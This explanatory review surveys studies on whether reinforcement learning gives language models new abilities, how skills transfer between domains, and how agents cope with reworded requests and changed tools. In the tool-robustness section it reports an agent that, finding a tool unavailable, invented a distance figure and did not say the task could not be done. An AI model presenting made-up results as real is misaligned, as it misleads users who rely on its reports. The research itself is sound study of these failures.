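A repeat of the main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to simplify logic circuits. Supervised training taught it to remove one gate at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the length limit, but rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it was tested on four increasingly hard groups of 40 circuits and solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them, with 16 attempts per circuit.

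In both experiments, the length limit created much of the difficulty, and the starting models might have solved more problems if they had been allowed longer answers. Training did teach the models to compress a procedure, but this doesn't show that they could do anything the starting models couldn't do with a higher limit. If a model keeps running out of space, it's worth raising the limit before concluding that the model lacks an ability.

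### Gains at the edge of competence

The difficulty of the training tasks could explain why these experiments had conflicting results. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using 100-million-parameter models trained from scratch on computer-generated word problems. The pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems from different ranges and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

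Zhang and colleagues found that on problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range they trained on. On longer problems, pass@128 rose consistently when they trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which were difficult for the base model but sometimes solved within 128 attempts. They call this range the model's "edge of competence", and the largest gain there was 42 percentage points. Training on problems that were too easy or much too hard worked less well, as expected, because the learning signal vanishes on such problems.

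Training at the edge of the model's ability also improved pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. So the model needs some early successes on the tasks used for training, but the benefit can extend to tasks it almost never solved before. As the model improves, a developer could find the new edge and train there again.

For reinforcement learning to carry a skill over to a new setting, pretraining also had to include that setting at least occasionally. Zhang and colleagues kept the arithmetic the same but changed the story around it, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. When simple examples of the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the skill did not carry over. At 1%, it carried over even to problems with 20 operations. These examples needed only two operations each, so they provided the basic skills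 without showing how to solve the long problems.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the crossing found by Yue and colleagues comes from familiar tests with little left to gain, and Yuan and colleagues argue something similar. This is plausible for common mathematics problems, but the pretraining data of the models that Yue and colleagues tested is secret, so the explanation risks the same circularity as guesses about a commercial model's training mix. The controlled experiment shows that coverage can produce the pattern, but not that it did so in the earlier study.

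Tool use could offer more room for improvement, because an agent can use what it finds to choose its next step. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends pass@k to measure this. Its metric, PASS@(k,T), is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts when each allows up to *T* rounds of interaction. To find the nationality of a film's director, for instance, an agent must find the director's name and then search for it. If each attempt allows only one search, more attempts won't let the agent do the second.

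A seven-billion-parameter model was trained on 200 questions and allowed up to five rounds per attempt. The table shows how many of 100 test questions each version solved at least once in 64 attempts. The imitation model learned from example searches for the same 200 questions.

| Type of question | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without tools | 84 | 84 | 89 |
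| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

Zhai and colleagues interpret the last row as evidence that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do when they must gather information in sequence. However, the trained agent gained five questions and lost one in each of the two search categories. If training had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The gain is too small to establish an expansion, and it isn't specific to sequential searches.

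The loss from imitation seems specific to the sequential questions. The reinforcement-learning agent could solve nine of these that the imitation agent could not, while the reverse was true of only one. The imitation agent also tried far fewer kinds of search, averaging 14.7 distinct sequences per question compared with 40.1 for the base model. A user who trains an agent on a few model answers should therefore check whether it has become less flexible.

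Zhai and colleagues themselves explain the improvement as reweighting, in which training makes useful strategies from the base model more probable without adding many new ones. Much of the dispute is therefore about the word "new". If training turns a sequence of familiar steps from almost impossible into common, researchers may disagree about whether to call it a new ability or sharpening. The practical change is the same for a user limited to 64 attempts.

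### What the reward contributes

A developer can sharpen a model without information about right answers by training it to favour outputs to which it already assigns high probability. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared this with rewarding correct answers, using the same training framework for both. On a mathematics test, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 63.5% when they rewarded probable outputs and stopped early. With more training, accuracy fell to 19.6%, because shorter outputs tend to be more probable and the model drifted towards them. When they rewarded correct answers, the model finished at 66.9%.

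On harder competition problems, a four-billion-parameter model also did consistently better with rewards for correct answers. These results show that rewarding correctness has a benefit that rewarding confidence alone doesn't, but they don't show that training added abilities, because the comparisons use pass@1. In the ten-task example, correct-answer rewards could produce the entire rise from 10% to 72% even though the base model could already solve every task.

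Some models improve even when a coin toss determines each reward, although such random rewards contain no information about which answers are right. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, examined this using saved copies of OLMo-2, a seven-billion-parameter model, from different points in its training.

Copies of a model saved early in pretraining barely improved with reinforcement learning, even when the rewards were correct. Later copies improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. After mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that uses more selective data, some runs improved greatly even with random rewards. Random rewards couldn't have taught those models which answers were right, so the gains must have come from abilities the models already had but seldom used.

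A further experiment trained two saved copies on the same stored attempts and random rewards. One copy came from the end of pretraining and the other from shortly afterwards, early in mid-training. When both trained on attempts the later copy had produced, accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points for the earlier copy and 13.7 for the later one. The contents of the rewarded answers therefore couldn't explain the difference. Gains also varied widely between runs. The best single run reached 80.0%, but runs in that group started at 13.5% and gained only 4.5 percentage points on average.

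A model's current accuracy can be a poor guide to what training will achieve. Mao and colleagues found two copies of a model that both scored 3.5% on generated arithmetic problems. When they rewarded correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5%, while the best run from the other reached 55%. Two models that look equally bad at a task may therefore need different remedies. Researchers can also use random rewards as a control. If random rewards produce about the same gain as rewards for correct answers, the gain isn't evidence that the verifier taught the model anything.

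### How far the evidence reaches

The studies involve a trade-off between realistic tasks and knowledge of what the model had learned before.

| Study | Model size | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 7 to 32 billion parameters | Existing tests of mathematics, code and visual reasoning |
| Wen and colleagues | 7 and 32 billion | Existing tests of mathematics and code |
| Zhai and colleagues | 7 billion | Existing questions, with a search tool limited to ten paragraphs |
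| Mittal and colleagues | 3 and 4 billion | Existing mathematics tests |
| Mao and colleagues | Mainly 7 billion | Mainly generated arithmetic problems |
| Yuan and colleagues | 8 billion | Invented functions and number puzzles |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | A small model trained from scratch, and 4 billion | Invented grammar and logic circuits |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 million | Generated word problems |

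The clearest new abilities appear on the most artificial tasks, partly because researchers can establish only on those tasks that an ability was rare or absent before training. Those experiments show that reinforcement learning can combine known skills into procedures that the starting model hardly ever produced, but they don't measure how often this happens in commercial training. Results on existing tests are mixed and depend on the training recipe and whether anyone checks the reasoning.

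The findings are less certain for larger models because, as Wen and colleagues note, cost has kept most studies to models of at most 32 billion parameters. The leading commercial models receive much more training, and outsiders usually can't compare them with their base models. More varied training might teach them more combinations of skills, while stronger pretraining might give them more existing abilities for reinforcement learning to sharpen. The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning usually sharpens existing abilities on familiar tasks, but adds new ones when training uses tasks that the model can almost do and already has the component skills for.

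A user can run a small version of the pass@k test without the base model. Suppose a company's model fails to reconcile two sets of accounts. The company could run 40 attempts and check them all. If four succeed, retrying with a dependable check may be enough. If none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, but relying on retries already looks expensive. Retries may also help less with a trained model, which can repeat the same mistake consistently, as most models did on the car wash question.

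The company could then test the steps separately, such as reading the entries, matching payments and explaining differences. If the model can do every step but not the whole job, it may lack only the ability to combine them, and a person or a program can do that for it by splitting the work. If it can't match payments even when given all the relevant entries, splitting the job there won't give it the missing skill, so that step needs a different tool, a person or more training.

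## Judging whether skill will carry over to other kinds of work

A company that has a model converting its database reports well may want to give it customer complaints or market research next. That changes both the subject and the standard for good work, which can cause failures even when the wording and tools stay the same. Researchers have found that training in one domain can improve a model's work in another, make almost no difference, or make it worse.

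### From mathematics to conversation

No program can check whether a travel recommendation is good, so developers train models for conversation using a reward model, a second model that has learned from people's choices to predict which responses they would prefer. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model trained this way and one trained on mathematics had different prompts and different rewards, so comparing them can't tell us which of the two caused any difference in how they perform.

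In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the rewards separately. In each run, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from either a verifier that compared the final answer with the known one or a reward model that never saw the known answer. Chat requests have no known answer, so only the reward model could score them.

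| Training prompts | Source of reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
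| Chat requests | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The first two scores are percentages of problems solved. The conversation scores are win rates against older GPT-4 models, with another language model as the judge.

Mathematics and programming scores improved by similar amounts in every run. Chat training raised the mathematics score almost as much as mathematics training did, even though only 4.4% of the chat requests concerned mathematics or statistics. The base model probably already had most of the ability and needed little to bring it out, as in the experiments with random rewards.

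In conversation, by contrast, mathematics training with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score to 27.2 in the first third of the run but only to 29.9 by the end. With web questions, the score was still rising when training stopped. However, General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained from the same base model on 46 times as many web questions, scored only 30.3, so adding more verifiable questions seems unlikely to help much. Replacing the verifier with a reward model added 4.4 points when training used mathematics prompts and 12.7 when it used web questions, and training on chat requests added more still. These results fit Karpathy's expectation that progress will be slower where work can't be checked automatically.

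Some of the improvement that carried over was probably basic, such as learning to end a response. Qwen3-4B-Base had no previous training as an assistant, and about a quarter of its Arena-Hard responses ran to the length limit. After mathematics training, only 3.2% did. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. Mathematics training raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training raised it to 35.1. The Llama result may be the better guide to commercial models, because they have also been trained as assistants.

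The gap also appeared in an eight-billion-parameter model, which scored 35.6 after mathematics training and 63.6 after chat training. The size of the advantage depends on the judge. A different one, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the four-billion-parameter model much lower scores, 8.9 after mathematics training and 21.9 after chat training. These tests also favor chat training, because the reward model and the judges both estimate which response is preferable. People using the models for real work might see a smaller difference.

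### From one agent environment to another

Training an agent in one domain may reduce its skill in others. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one text environment at a time and tested it in three others. Supervised training had already given the model some success in each environment. The last column of the table shows the percentage drop in the sum of the model's success rates in the three other environments.

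| Training environment | Gain there (points) | Average characters per state | Average steps per attempt | Fall in combined success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld (laboratory experiments) | 20.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 | 9% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | 35.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 | 14% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 28.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 | 26% |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 60.6 | 1,572 | 42.0 | 29% |

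A state is the description of the situation that the model reads before each action. Liu and colleagues conclude that training harms performance on other tasks less when the training tasks have states that contain a lot of information and require long plans. SciWorld and Sokoban have both features. WebShop has detailed pages but needs shorter plans, and ALFWorld has the shortest descriptions.

Realism mattered less. Success in SciWorld, which is set in a laboratory, fell from 18.0% to 10.0% after training on ALFWorld's household chores, even though the two involve the same kinds of action. After training on the abstract box puzzle instead, it fell to 13.0%.

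Training in ALFWorld also produced the largest gain in its own environment, so the model may have forgotten more only because it had learned more. Liu and colleagues checked this by training longer in the two better environments, Sokoban and SciWorld. The gain in Sokoban passed 65 points, and the combined loss elsewhere grew from 14% to 18%. The gain in SciWorld reached about 41 points, with a loss of 16% elsewhere. Both losses were still well below those from training in WebShop and ALFWorld.

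Four environments are too few to establish a rule, and the plan lengths of ALFWorld and SciWorld differ by only 1.5 steps. The evidence for the amount of information is better, because Liu and colleagues changed it directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to some of the training states. Combined success in the other environments was then higher than after ordinary training, by 5.7% when the model was trained on Sokoban, 7.0% on ALFWorld and 33.4% on WebShop. It was still below its starting level in all three cases, so the added details only reduced the damage.

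### From office work to programming

Surge AI reports more encouraging results, but it sells training data and environments to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in showing that training transfers. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) describe the most surprising one in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a 122-billion-parameter model, on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 problems in real code repositories, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

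The trained model solved 77 problems that the original had failed, which means it failed about 35 that the original had solved. A split that uneven is unlikely to be due to chance, but Ritchie and colleagues made only one training run, so we don't know whether a second run would give the same result.

Surge AI's researchers think the model learned better working habits, such as keeping the original requirements in view and checking whether a job is complete. They compare it to an engineer who spends a year planning weddings and returns better at managing complicated projects. In one office task, the untrained model read part of a spreadsheet, found 44 books and treated them as the whole catalogue. The trained model first confirmed that two views of the workbook gave the same 347 authors. In a programming task, the untrained model removed some functions without looking for other code that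 used them, while the trained model found and updated that code. The researchers picked these pairs from tasks that the trained model had newly solved, so we can't use them to judge how common the improvement was. But the share of programming attempts in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%.

The comparison doesn't fully establish the cause. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 3,000 successful office attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and it may have picked up some of its habits from those examples rather than from the rewards. Ritchie and colleagues also didn't compare office training with the same amount of programming training, so their results don't show that office tasks are the best way to make a model better at programming.

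In an earlier report on this training collection, Surge AI gives a gain of 17.3 percentage points on office tasks held back from training, but smaller gains of 9.6, 5.3 and 3.5 points on three outside tests of tool use. The largest of these three gains was on Toolathlon, which shares its name with the training collection and covers similar work. A buyer who saw only the result for the held-back tasks would overestimate the gain on other tasks.

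A later Surge experiment tested transfer only within programming. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks and improved its scores on six outside programming benchmarks by 4.7 to 20.0 points. This supports transfer to new programming work, but we can't use it to predict performance on contracts or complaints.

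Surge's office training improved performance in other domains, while the training by Liu and colleagues mostly made it worse. Surge used a much larger model and trained it on 27 task categories instead of a single environment. Either difference could matter, and no experiment has separated them.

### Can a simulation prepare a model for the real job?

In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) is more doubtful that skill will transfer to other professions. He starts from the "sim-to-real gap", the difference between a robot's performance in simulation and in the physical world. The company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and reported that the real robot could walk without further adjustment. Hammering is harder to simulate because the result depends on the forces and friction between hand and hammer. If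 the simulation gets these slightly wrong, it may reward a technique that fails with a real hammer.

Lee argues that programming and mathematics are more like walking. Python follows the same rules in training as at work, and the Lean language lets a computer check mathematical proofs. But almost every white-collar job also involves other people and events outside the computer, which he considers nearly impossible to simulate. He thinks this explains why AI has had modest effects outside programming and mathematics, and he doesn't expect massive disruption of other professions in 2027 or 2028.

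A developer could build a simulated landlord that meets all of Karpathy's conditions for practice, but the model might learn tactics that work only on the simulation.

The experiment by Ritchie and colleagues is the best evidence against Lee's argument. If practice with spreadsheets can improve programming, developers may not need an accurate simulation of every profession. They could train models in general working habits where simulation is easy and rely on those habits carrying over to other work. A program graded every office task in the experiment, which also shows that developers can simulate at least some white-collar work.

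However, the skill transferred to programming, where Lee already expects training to match reality. Ritchie and colleagues didn't measure whether practice on simulated office tasks improves work with real clients, which would be a harder test. Yin and colleagues' results give Lee some support, because skill trained with a verifier carried over only partly to conversation. They also complicate his case, because training against a reward model, which is a crude simulation of human judgement, did help.

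Lee's explanation is also hard to test from the modest effects alone, because slow purchasing, legal liability and old habits could delay the effects of a capable model just as much. The office experiment weakens the claim that every profession needs its own faithful simulation, but Lee's central point about work with other people still looks plausible.

### From benchmark tasks to research

AI research is a useful test because it combines programming, which developers can simulate well, with decisions that no program can grade. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when a model's data has changed. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing power for experiments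 and web access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents had tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. One agent settled on a method after five hours, though it had planned to explore for 42.

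Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw most of the same failures. But they studied only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions themselves. Some of the core team were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The low scores are therefore early evidence about one kind of research. Agents do not have this difficulty with every long project, since a similar agent built and released an iPhone app in the group's previous experiment.

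Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as reported by R&D World, shows a similar gap between answering science questions and doing research. Models reached 93% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 81.2% for human experts. But the best systems scored below 20% on ReplicationBench, which tests whether they can reproduce astrophysics papers. On PaperArena, another research benchmark, the best system scored 38.8%, compared with 83.5% for experts with doctorates. Models released since may do better, but high scores on science questions didn't guarantee that models could do research.

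### Lack of skill, missing context or unclear criteria

A failure in a new domain doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill. The model may not have the facts it needs, or nobody may have explained what a good result looks like. Unclear criteria probably don't explain the low replication scores, because the published result gives a definite target. The model may lack the skill, but a paper may also omit details needed to repeat the work.

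The research agents had more than one of these problems. Both final papers exceeded a page limit in the agents' instructions. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost track of instructions as the software condensed their growing context. The limit was clear, and the agents didn't lack the skill to meet it, since they could certainly have written shorter papers.

The standard for a publishable paper was less definite, but the agents had automated reviewers, which caught many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started over with a better approach. Clearer criteria might still have helped, because the automated reviews mixed fatal faults with minor ones. But the agents had identified the work as failing and had most of their budget left, which suggests that they also lacked judgement or creativity,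 though the researchers disagree about which.

A user can tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a model does badly at choosing which customer complaints deserve a director's attention. The company could first give the model each customer's history. If its choices improve, some context was missing. The company could then write down the criteria in order of importance and ask two experienced managers to apply them to the same complaints. If the managers often disagree, the criteria are still unclear and the model's score means little. If they agree and the model still fails with the same information, it probably lacks the skill.

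### Signs that skill will or won't carry over

The signs below can only help a user decide how cautious to be in a first trial. Transfer is more likely in these cases:

- The new work also has definite right answers. Mathematics training with a verifier raised Qwen3-4B-Base's programming score by 24.4 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming.
- The new work depends on habits that the old work also required, such as gathering scattered evidence and checking the result. Ritchie and colleagues found more testing and better results in programming after office training.
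- The developer has already trained the model on the new domain, even if later training concentrated on something else. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, training on Sokoban cut success in WebShop by 56% in a version without the earlier supervised stage. The loss was only 11% in the version whose supervised stage had included WebShop.

It is less likely in these:

- People judge the quality of the new work, and most of the model's training used a verifier. Mathematics training added only 2.5 points to the AlpacaEval score of the Llama model that could already follow instructions.
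- The model learned to act without reasoning first. After ALFWorld training, it succeeded at 30.5% of WebShop tasks with step-by-step reasoning, but at only 1.0% when Liu and colleagues had switched reasoning off in both training and testing.
- The job may require abandoning an approach and starting again. Neither of the main research agents did this, although their own reviewing software never accepted a draft.
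- The evidence for the new domain comes from exam questions. The AI Index describes a review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI, in which nearly half relied on such questions and only 5% used real clinical data. A high score in the other studies tells a hospital little about how the model will handle its patients' records.

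## Testing an agent under changed wording, tools and software

An agent can fail even when the subject and the standard for good work stay the same. Suppose the company's agent converts database reports reliably, and then a new manager starts writing the requests, or a supplier renames a command in the query tool. The correct reports haven't changed, and a human analyst would probably adjust within minutes. The agent may not adjust, and its score on an ordinary test is a poor predictor of whether it will.

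### What a held-out test keeps constant

Developers usually test a model on questions kept out of its training. A good score shows that the model didn't just memorise answers. But these questions normally come from the same source as the training questions, with the same format and mix of difficulty.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, examined how much such a score reveals about models trained with reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another directly on its test questions, which would normally be cheating. They then gave both copies the test questions. The Oracle Performance Gap is the cheating copy's lead, as a share of its own score:

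gap = (accuracy after training on test questions − accuracy after training on training questions) ÷ accuracy after training on test questions

Copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, were trained with or without the test questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. When the copies learned by imitation, the one trained with the test questions scored 64.2% and the one trained without them scored 42.0%, a relative gap of (64.2 − 42.0) ÷ 64.2, or about 35%. When they learned by reinforcement learning, training on the test questions gave no advantage. The copy trained with them scored 74.00% and the other scored 74.04%, a relative gap of −0.05%.

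| Benchmark | Before training | Reinforcement learning on training questions | Reinforcement learning on test questions | Gap, reinforcement learning | Gap, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% | 34.6% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% | 4.7% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% | 36.0% |

Chen and colleagues also found small gaps with another training algorithm, with a Llama model, and on medical and logical questions. They conclude that testing on unseen questions is no longer enough to distinguish a model that generalises from one that has fitted the benchmark.

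A gap near zero could also mean that the model has learned a general skill, which would let it do equally well on seen and unseen questions. Reinforcement learning may also be bad at memorising, since a question that the model always fails provides no training signal. Even the copy trained on the test questions improved by only about five points on MATH. The comparison with imitation is imperfect too, because imitation left the model below its starting score of 68.8% even when it trained on the test questions. The held-out score therefore can't show whether the skill is general or shallow, because it measures performance only under the conditions that the two sets of questions share.

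Chen and colleagues varied one of those conditions, difficulty, by splitting MATH problems into five levels and training a separate copy of the model on each. Copies trained on hard problems could also solve easy ones, while copies trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones, but their average scores across all five levels were nearly identical. The researchers also report weak results when they changed the kind of question or altered its premises. The difficulty test shows that an average can hide a large difference between models, but it isn't evidence about wording or tools, because a harder problem is a different task.

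### Changing the words of a request

The car wash question is the best-known failure of this kind. Li and colleagues studied the error in six open models and report that the distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal of the trip. This ratio compares two cues under particular conditions and isn't an error rate, so it can't be used to predict how often a model will fail at other errands. Wu and colleagues found that stronger models also have the problem in their broader test of misleading requests.

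Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how ordinary rewording affects agents that use tools. They built 12 simulated tools for looking up places in Beijing. One tool turns a phone number into a place's name, another turns a name into coordinates, and others calculate distances or return ticket prices. A request may need up to six lookups in the right order. The researchers replaced the real names and phone numbers with random ones so that a model couldn't answer from memory.

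The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate correct solutions and another with GRPO, using 6,050 requests. They then had a language model reword the 880 test requests in two ways. It made some indirect or colloquial, such as by turning a request for the distance in metres between two points into a question about the "meter gap". For others, it kept the original request but surrounded it with several sentences of friendly chat.

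| Requests | Untrained model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Rephrased | 20.9% | 78.3% | 74.8% |
| Padded with irrelevant text | 14.0% | 75.2% | 61.0% |

The agent trained with reinforcement learning scored nine points higher on the original requests but 14 points lower on the padded ones. A developer who tested only the original wording would therefore have chosen the agent that did worse with chatty users. Between 40 and 280 training steps, the agent's accuracy on padded requests rose from 38.9% to 61.0%, but the gap between its accuracy on original and padded requests also grew, from 15 points to 30.

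Some of the drop probably occurred because the reworded requests were harder to understand. The distance request originally labelled one point as a location and the other as a name. The rephrased version left out both labels, so the agent had to work out what a random string of letters was. The untrained model also lost half its accuracy when requests were padded, which suggests that padding made them harder to follow. But the imitation agent lost only seven points on the padded requests, so the extra difficulty doesn't fully explain a loss of 30 points.

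We shouldn't overstate the imitation agent's resilience. An earlier checkpoint of the agent scored 84.7% on padded requests but only about 66% on the originals, and it is hard to see why irrelevant text would help.

### Changing the tools

Lv and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern when they kept the requests the same and changed the tools. Most of their tests altered one tool at a time. Where they repeated a change on several tools, the table gives the average.

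| What changed | Untrained model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| The key word that introduces a tool's inputs | 31.8% | 81.6% | 92.4% |
| A small addition to a tool's name | 29.3% | 76.7% | 90.6% |
| A synonym for a tool's name | 27.2% | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| A random string as a tool's name | 22.4% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| A familiar name now belongs to a tool that does something else | 20.8% | 49.8% | 68.7% |
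| The format of the results | 29.3% | 82.2% | 90.5% |
| The rule for calculating a discount | 29.2% | 72.7% | 92.4% |
| An error message names a replacement tool | 23.1% | 57.3% | 89.1% |
| An error message gives a new setting | 29.5% | 57.6% | 83.7% |
| An error message gives no advice | 22.2% | 55.3% | 67.7% |
| The tool returns nothing | 19.8% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| The order in which lookups depend on each other | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% |

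Renaming the tools barely affected the agent trained with reinforcement learning, as long as the descriptions were accurate. The imitation agent relied more on the names. When the distance tool kept its name but was newly described as always returning the distance from Beijing to Shanghai, both agents still sometimes called it. In one case, the imitation agent reported that fixed distance as the answer.

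The two agents differed most in how they used error messages. In one example, the distance tool returned an error message that gave the new required setting, "mode=3" instead of "mode=2". The agent trained with reinforcement learning repeated the call with the new setting. The imitation agent invented a meaning for the new mode and looked up an unrelated phone number. Lv and colleagues suggest that this happened because the imitation agent had trained only on clean solutions in which every call succeeded, so it could do well in training while mostly ignoring what a tool returned. The other agent had met failures in its own training and lost reward if it ignored them.

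This is a reasonable explanation, but practice with errors didn't help much when the error was uninformative. When a tool returned nothing or an error without advice, the agent trained with reinforcement learning lost 24 to 29 points, even though another tool could do the same job. Its score also fell below 44% when the researchers reversed the order of the lookups. Both agents often kept using the old order, even though the documentation described the new one.

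A further test removed the alternative tool, so the correct response was to say the task couldn't be done. The untrained model did this in 12.2% of cases and the imitation agent in only 0.2%. The agent trained with reinforcement learning usually noticed the failure but often made up an answer. In one run it wrote that the distance tool was unavailable, then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres. Lv and colleagues blame the reward, since every training problem had an answer and the agent received no reward for declining. For most users, this is worse than stopping, because a made-up figure looks like a real one.

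Simulated tools might fail in artificial ways, so the researchers also replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service and retrained both agents. They saw the same general patterns. The study still covers only one small model and one family of tasks. Its most useful finding may be that the agent that did better with changed tools did worse with changed wording, so robustness isn't a single quality.

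### Learning one tool schema too well

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, looked more closely at the tool schema, the names and formats through which a model calls its tools. They used ALFWorld, the text environment of household chores, and gave the agent three ways to express the same actions. To go to a drawer, it had to write one of these:

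- **Original schema:** `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`
- **Renamed schema:** `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")`
- **Regrouped schema:** `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`

The original and renamed schemas have 13 tools each. The regrouped schema combines them into five, and the agent selects the action through a parameter. The chores and the possible actions are the same in all three. Each prompt describes the current schema, so an agent that reads the instructions has the information it needs to use the tools.

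Kim and colleagues also varied the harness. The basic harness gave a one-line description of each tool and the plain result of each action. The middle one added a list of the tools that would work in the current situation. The full one also explained when to use each tool and stated what the agent was carrying. The researchers trained every agent on the original schema only and tested each one in the harness it had trained in. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 274 chores, averaged over three runs.

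| Training | Harness | Original schema | Renamed schema | Regrouped schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Basic | 7.4% | 7.9% | 13.5% |
| None | Middle | 16.1% | 30.3% | 26.6% |
| None | Full | 29.0% | 26.3% | 35.8% |
| GRPO | Basic | 55.6% | 54.3% | 2.7% |
| GRPO | Middle | 76.2% | 78.2% | 63.6% |
| GRPO | Full | 77.9% | 74.8% | 53.0% |
| GiGPO | Basic | 81.0% | 74.9% | 33.2% |
| GiGPO | Middle | 83.0% | 83.0% | 37.8% |
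| GiGPO | Full | 86.9% | 82.5% | 69.6% |

GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps, instead of giving every step in an attempt the same advantage.

The most striking result is in the fourth row, where GRPO in the basic harness raised success from 7.4% to 55.6% on the original schema but lowered it from 13.5% to 2.7% on the regrouped schema. Training had made the agent worse at using tools that it could previously sometimes use. The regrouped schema can't have been harder in itself, because the untrained model did better with it than with the original in all three harnesses.

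Many of the failed calls had a sensible purpose but the wrong form. An agent trained with GiGPO wrote calls such as `GoTo("countertop 1")` and `goto_dresser()`, which don't exist in any of the schemas. In the basic harness, 81.2% of its calls had an invalid format. In the full harness, 95.7% were valid, but about a third of those were for actions that were impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a closed drawer.

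Good results with the renamed schema did not reliably predict good results with the regrouped one. The GiGPO agent in the middle harness scored 83.0% with both the original and the renamed tools but 37.8% after the researchers regrouped them, so a company that tested only new names would have missed the drop. The effect of renaming also depended on model size. A three-billion-parameter agent trained with GRPO in the basic harness fell from 56.0% to 19.7% after the renaming alone, while the larger agent lost about one point.

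More information in the harness usually reduced the damage, but under GRPO the middle harness did better than the full one on the regrouped schema. The list of usable tools came from the simulator, which has every rule of its small world built in. Real software often can't provide such a list.

A smaller experiment on WebShop, the online shopping environment, gave similar results when researchers replaced a general clicking tool with five specialised ones. With the basic harness, a GiGPO agent's success rate fell from 54.7% to 33.5%, and its average number of tool calls rose from about 5 to 11. When the harness also listed the product options already selected, success fell only from 65.3% to 61.9%. Extra tool calls may raise a company's costs before it notices more failures.

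Kim and colleagues limit their conclusions to small and medium-sized open models trained for a narrow job. Commercial models were probably trained on many more tools, so we shouldn't expect their performance to collapse when a tool is renamed. The risk looks greatest for a company that trains its own small agent on one fixed set of tools.

### Changing the harness around the same model

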